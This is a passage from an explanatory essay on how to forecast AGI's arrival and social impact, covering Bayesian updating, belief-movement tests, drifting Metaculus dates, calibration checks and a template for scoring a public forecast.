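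People often break this rule by counting every outcome as support. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described witch trials in which judges took both a woman's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. Someone who takes each quiet year after AGI as proof that AI changes little, and dismisses each disruption as temporary, makes the same mistake, because a quiet year can raise their confidence only if a disruption would have lowered it.

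A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict which way her forecast will move next. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, explains why in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that her confidence will soon rise. But it would rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

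Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report, he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that the kind of advanced systems that could cause one would be developed. Together, these figures implied only an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems existed. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more worried than that, so his 5% was too low.

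The same exercise works for the social half of Altman's forecast. Someone who sees a 90% chance of little social change if AGI arrives should imagine that a company has just started selling a system that passed in all 30 test occupations. If she thinks she would then lower her estimate to 60%, she should lower it today.

A forecaster should make an exception for changes in her estimate that she wouldn't endorse. Carlsmith's example is a person with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand, because she will learn nothing new about safety by boarding. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether her future self will be better informed or just more frightened. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen much more of it by then.

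Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely large changes can be. Carlsmith notes that there should never be more than a 50% chance that a probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone who gives the November 2024 forecast 13% should therefore see at most a 50% chance that she will ever reach 26%. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. A panelist who expects, on average, to raise her forecast again next year should raise it now.

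### Who would be surprised by "surprisingly little"?

Anyone who expects little change can't also expect to be surprised by it. If a forecaster gives little change an 80% chance and it happens, her surprisal is 0.3 bits. When she predicts "surprisingly little" change, she can therefore mean that it would surprise other people or her earlier self, but not that it would surprise her now. Altman was describing his earlier expectations when he said in 2026 that he had expected AI to do more damage to entry-level jobs by then.

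Those other people's surprise would depend on the probability they gave to little change if AGI arrived. For someone who gave it 5%, little change would have 4.3 bits of surprisal and a Weaver index of 18. For someone who accepts the illustrative 52% from the strict calculation, it would have 0.9 bits and an index just below 1, about the same as a coin landing heads. The economists in Karger's survey would be only slightly more surprised, since their forecasts for rapid AI progress imply a chance of somewhat less than 50%.

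Carlsmith's essay suggests another reading of "surprisingly little". He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. He has also noticed the opposite reaction, when a feat that once sounded alarming seems ordinary because he is watching it in the same apartment, with the same back pain. Altman may have meant that life after AGI will feel oddly normal even to people who saw it coming. That could well be true, but it is a forecast about feelings, and none of the six questions for November 2029 tests it. An organiser could add a survey question on how people expect to feel, then ask the same people in 2029 how they do feel.

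### How much a belief should move

The average direction of a forecaster's changes isn't the only thing that anyone can check without knowing the right answer. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how to check their size as well. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For anyone who updates correctly,

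expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To prove this for one step, let p be the current probability and q the new one. The average of q must equal p, so the expected squared change is the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty goes from p − p² to q − q², and because q averages p, the expected fall is also the average of q² minus p².

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

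A forecaster who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. By the time the question is settled, her total movement, measured as the sum of her squared changes in probability, should also average 0.16, whether she learns the answer gradually or all at once. If she learns it all at once, she moves by 0.8², or 0.64, when the answer is yes and by 0.2², or 0.04, when it is no. Weighted by their probabilities of 20% and 80%, these average 0.16. If she stops while still unsure, her total movement should average less.

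A single path can move well above the average without being proof of anything. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a sound belief that starts at 20% still has up to a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.2 in total, which is roughly the movement from swinging between 20% and 60% fourteen times. A single path with very little movement isn't proof of anything either, because many sound beliefs move slowly towards the truth. The test is much more informative when applied to many questions.

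Augenblick and Rabin ran this test on more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, nearly passed the test after the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Too much movement can mean that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before, while too little can mean that she underreacts or clings to her first impression.

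It is easy to overreact to AI news. A reader's comment on *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of a forecaster who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. If her forecasts are calibrated, each rise has at most a two-thirds chance of happening and each fall at most seven-eighths, so the whole sequence has less than a 0.5% chance. A forecaster who raises her probability of AGI after every launch and lowers it after every disappointing review is probably changing her forecast too much.

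The test needs forecasts stated as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such limit applies to a series of expected values, such as successive inflation forecasts, unless we also know how wide the range of possible values is. AGI forecasts stated as dates have the same problem.

### When the predicted date keeps moving

In August 2025, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was around April 2027. By late July 2026, it was August 2028. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the median wait grew from about 20 months to about 25.

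Some of this movement was to be expected. As time passes without the event, the forecaster rules out the dates that have gone by, and the median of the remaining dates is later. How much later depends on how she had spread her probability over possible dates. The table assumes that the median wait was 20 months in August 2025 and that 11 months then passed without the event or any other relevant evidence.

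| Belief in August 2025 | Movement of the median after 11 months |
|---|---|
| Equally likely in each of the next 40 months, and certain by then | 5.5 months later |
| A constant chance of 3.4% in each remaining month | 11 months later |
| Even odds that the monthly chance is 6.5% or 1.5% | 16.5 months later |

If the crowd starts with even odds on a fast and a slow rate, each month without the event makes the fast rate less likely and moves the median date later by more than a month. Passing time could therefore explain the whole 16-month shift without any mistake by the crowd.

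Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine also receded faster than time passed. This explanation makes that a weaker warning sign, but it is still one. In the two-rate example, the forecast date recedes by only about one month per month once the fast rate has become very unlikely, so the explanation will fail if Metaculus's date keeps receding by 16 months every 11 months for several years. It is also incomplete, because there was a lot of AI news during those 11 months, and different people may have been answering by the end.

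The shift is easier to judge as a probability for a fixed date. Assuming a constant monthly chance, the August 2025 median implied an 83% chance of weakly general AI by November 2029, and the July 2026 median implied 67%. The earlier forecast also implied a 32% chance that the event would happen within those 11 months, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 68% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 75%. The weighted average of these is 83%, so even a perfectly coherent crowd would most likely have lowered its forecast. Eleven months passing without the event is enough to explain the fall from 83% to 75%. The remaining eight points came either from new information or from a belief about the wait like the one with two rates.

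A probability can also rise without anything surprising happening. Carlsmith describes passengers on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign marks the river as safe a mile before the place where the waterfall would be. One in ten such waterfalls is deadly, so the risk of death starts at 8%. The passengers should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise their estimate of that risk to 10%, although they will probably survive.

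As months pass without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the deadline in Altman's forecast falls. But the chance of little social change given AGI rises, because any AGI that does arrive will have less time to affect society. The table applies both changes to the illustrative strict calculation, keeping its 3% monthly rate of social change and its allowance for other shocks.

| If AGI has not arrived by | AGI by November 2029 | Little change given AGI | Both |
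|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| November 2027 | 18% | 60% | 11% |
| November 2028 | 10% | 71% | 7% |

A forecaster who publishes such a table in 2026 can later show which of her revisions were due to the passage of time and which to news.

Quiet months are usually weak evidence. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers two equally likely theories about sending new weapons to Ukraine. Under one, each new weapon brings a 2% risk that Vladimir Putin will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and under the other there is no risk. After three new weapons and no nuclear attack, the odds have only moved from 50–50 to 48.5–51.5. Similarly, a forecaster might think it equally likely that AGI has a 3% monthly chance of pushing society over a threshold and that it has no chance. After three calm months with AGI, the 3% theory would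 still have a 48% chance of being true, and after a year, 41%. A few calm months after AGI arrives would therefore be far too few to declare Altman right.

### Updating on one new result

Some results deserve a much larger update. Suppose that early in 2027 an independent laboratory reports that an AI system has outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in 15 of the 30 occupations in the strict test. The forecaster starts at 25% for strict AGI by November 2029. She needs two more numbers, both made up here:

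- If strict AGI is going to arrive by the deadline, there is a 30% chance of such a result this early.
- If it isn't, there is a 5% chance.

Bayes' rule gives

(0.25 × 0.30) / (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 67%

The calculation is quicker with odds. Her starting odds are 1 to 3, and the result is six times as likely if AGI is coming, so her new odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is 67%. If early 2027 passes without such a result, her forecast falls to about 20%. The result had an 11% chance beforehand, so the possible rise of 42 points and the possible fall of 5 balance when each is weighted by its probability.

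The 5% affects the answer as much as the 30% does, but people rarely think about it. Companies can choose which tests to publicise, and a system might do well in half the occupations because those tests suited it. If such a result would appear 15% of the time without AGI on the way, the ratio is only 2, and the forecaster should raise the probability to 40%.

She also has to revise her chance of little social change given AGI. Such a strong result so early makes AGI more likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028, which would leave time for it to affect jobs before the deadline. If she lowers that chance from 52% to 40%, her joint forecast rises from 13% to 27%. If she kept it at 52%, the joint forecast would rise to 35%.

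Most news about AI is much weaker evidence than this. A result that is only 1.1 times as likely if AGI is coming as it is if AGI isn't coming should move her from 25% to 27%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster can guard against both errors by writing down the two likelihoods before she looks at her new probability. She will then usually react less to a product launch and more to a careful independent test.

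### How many forecasts it takes to expose overconfidence

A single surprise might be bad luck, so a forecaster needs many outcomes to tell whether she is overconfident. Suppose she has made 20 independent forecasts at 90% each. If 90% was the right probability, she should expect 18 to come true, and 14 or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time. If only 14 come true, overconfidence is therefore a much better explanation than luck.

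Getting 15 or more hits doesn't show that she is well calibrated. If her "90%" events really happen 70% of the time, which is serious overconfidence, she will still get 15 or more hits in about 42% of such sets. If they happen 80% of the time, she will do so in about 80% of sets. With 100 forecasts, the equivalent warning threshold is 82 hits or fewer, and someone whose true rate is 80% will score that low about 73% of the time.

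There will never be that many forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and those that exist often depend on the same few models, so the effective sample is even smaller. The six questions for November 2029 don't add much to it, because a severe recession could decide several of them at once.

A forecaster can instead test her calibration on questions that resolve sooner, on subjects as varied as elections, drug trials, inflation and benchmark scores, making at least 20 forecasts at each confidence level she uses often. Good calibration on these questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on AGI. But if only 14 of her 20 short-term "90%" forecasts come true, she has no good reason to trust her 90% forecast about 2029.

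### A template for a public forecast

Someone else should be able to score a public forecast without asking the forecaster what she meant. The forecast needs a question with resolution criteria, a probability, an interval for at least one measured quantity, and a list of outcomes that would surprise her. The list should include both surprisingly fast and surprisingly slow AI progress, because if it covers only fast progress, she can explain away slow progress.

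Setting review dates keeps her from updating only when the news is exciting. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, and they recommend concrete triggers for rethinking a forecast. Their examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

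The filled-in version below uses the strict definition. Its probabilities for AGI and for the joint forecast come from the illustrative calculation, and the other numbers are placeholders for each author to replace.

| Part | Example, dated 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question | By 30 November 2029, is a system that meets the strict definition on sale, and are the answers to questions 3 to 6 all no? |
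| Probability | 13%, from a 25% chance of AGI and a 52% chance of little change given AGI |
| Plausible range | 5% to 25%, depending on the inputs |
| Interval | US unemployment in late 2029, averaged over three months: 80% credible interval from 3.5% to 8% |
| Surprise: AI faster than expected | Strict AGI on sale by November 2027: 8%, or 3.6 bits |
| Surprise: AI slower than expected | No system passes in even 5 of the 30 occupations by November 2028: 5%, or 4.3 bits |
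| Surprise: more social change | US unemployment above 10% in late 2029: 4%, or 4.6 bits |
| Surprise: less social change | If strict AGI is on sale by November 2027, unemployment is still below 4.5% and growth between 1% and 3% two years later: 10%, or 3.3 bits |
| Expected drift | If AGI has not arrived, 11% in November 2027 and 7% in November 2028 |
| Reviews | The end of every May and November, and within two weeks of either of Sarma's triggers |
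| Scoring | Logarithmic score, published in December 2029 |

At each review, the author adds a dated row with her probability, the evidence that changed it and the two likelihoods she used. She leaves the old rows in place so readers can add up the changes in her probability and see whether she learned enough to justify them.
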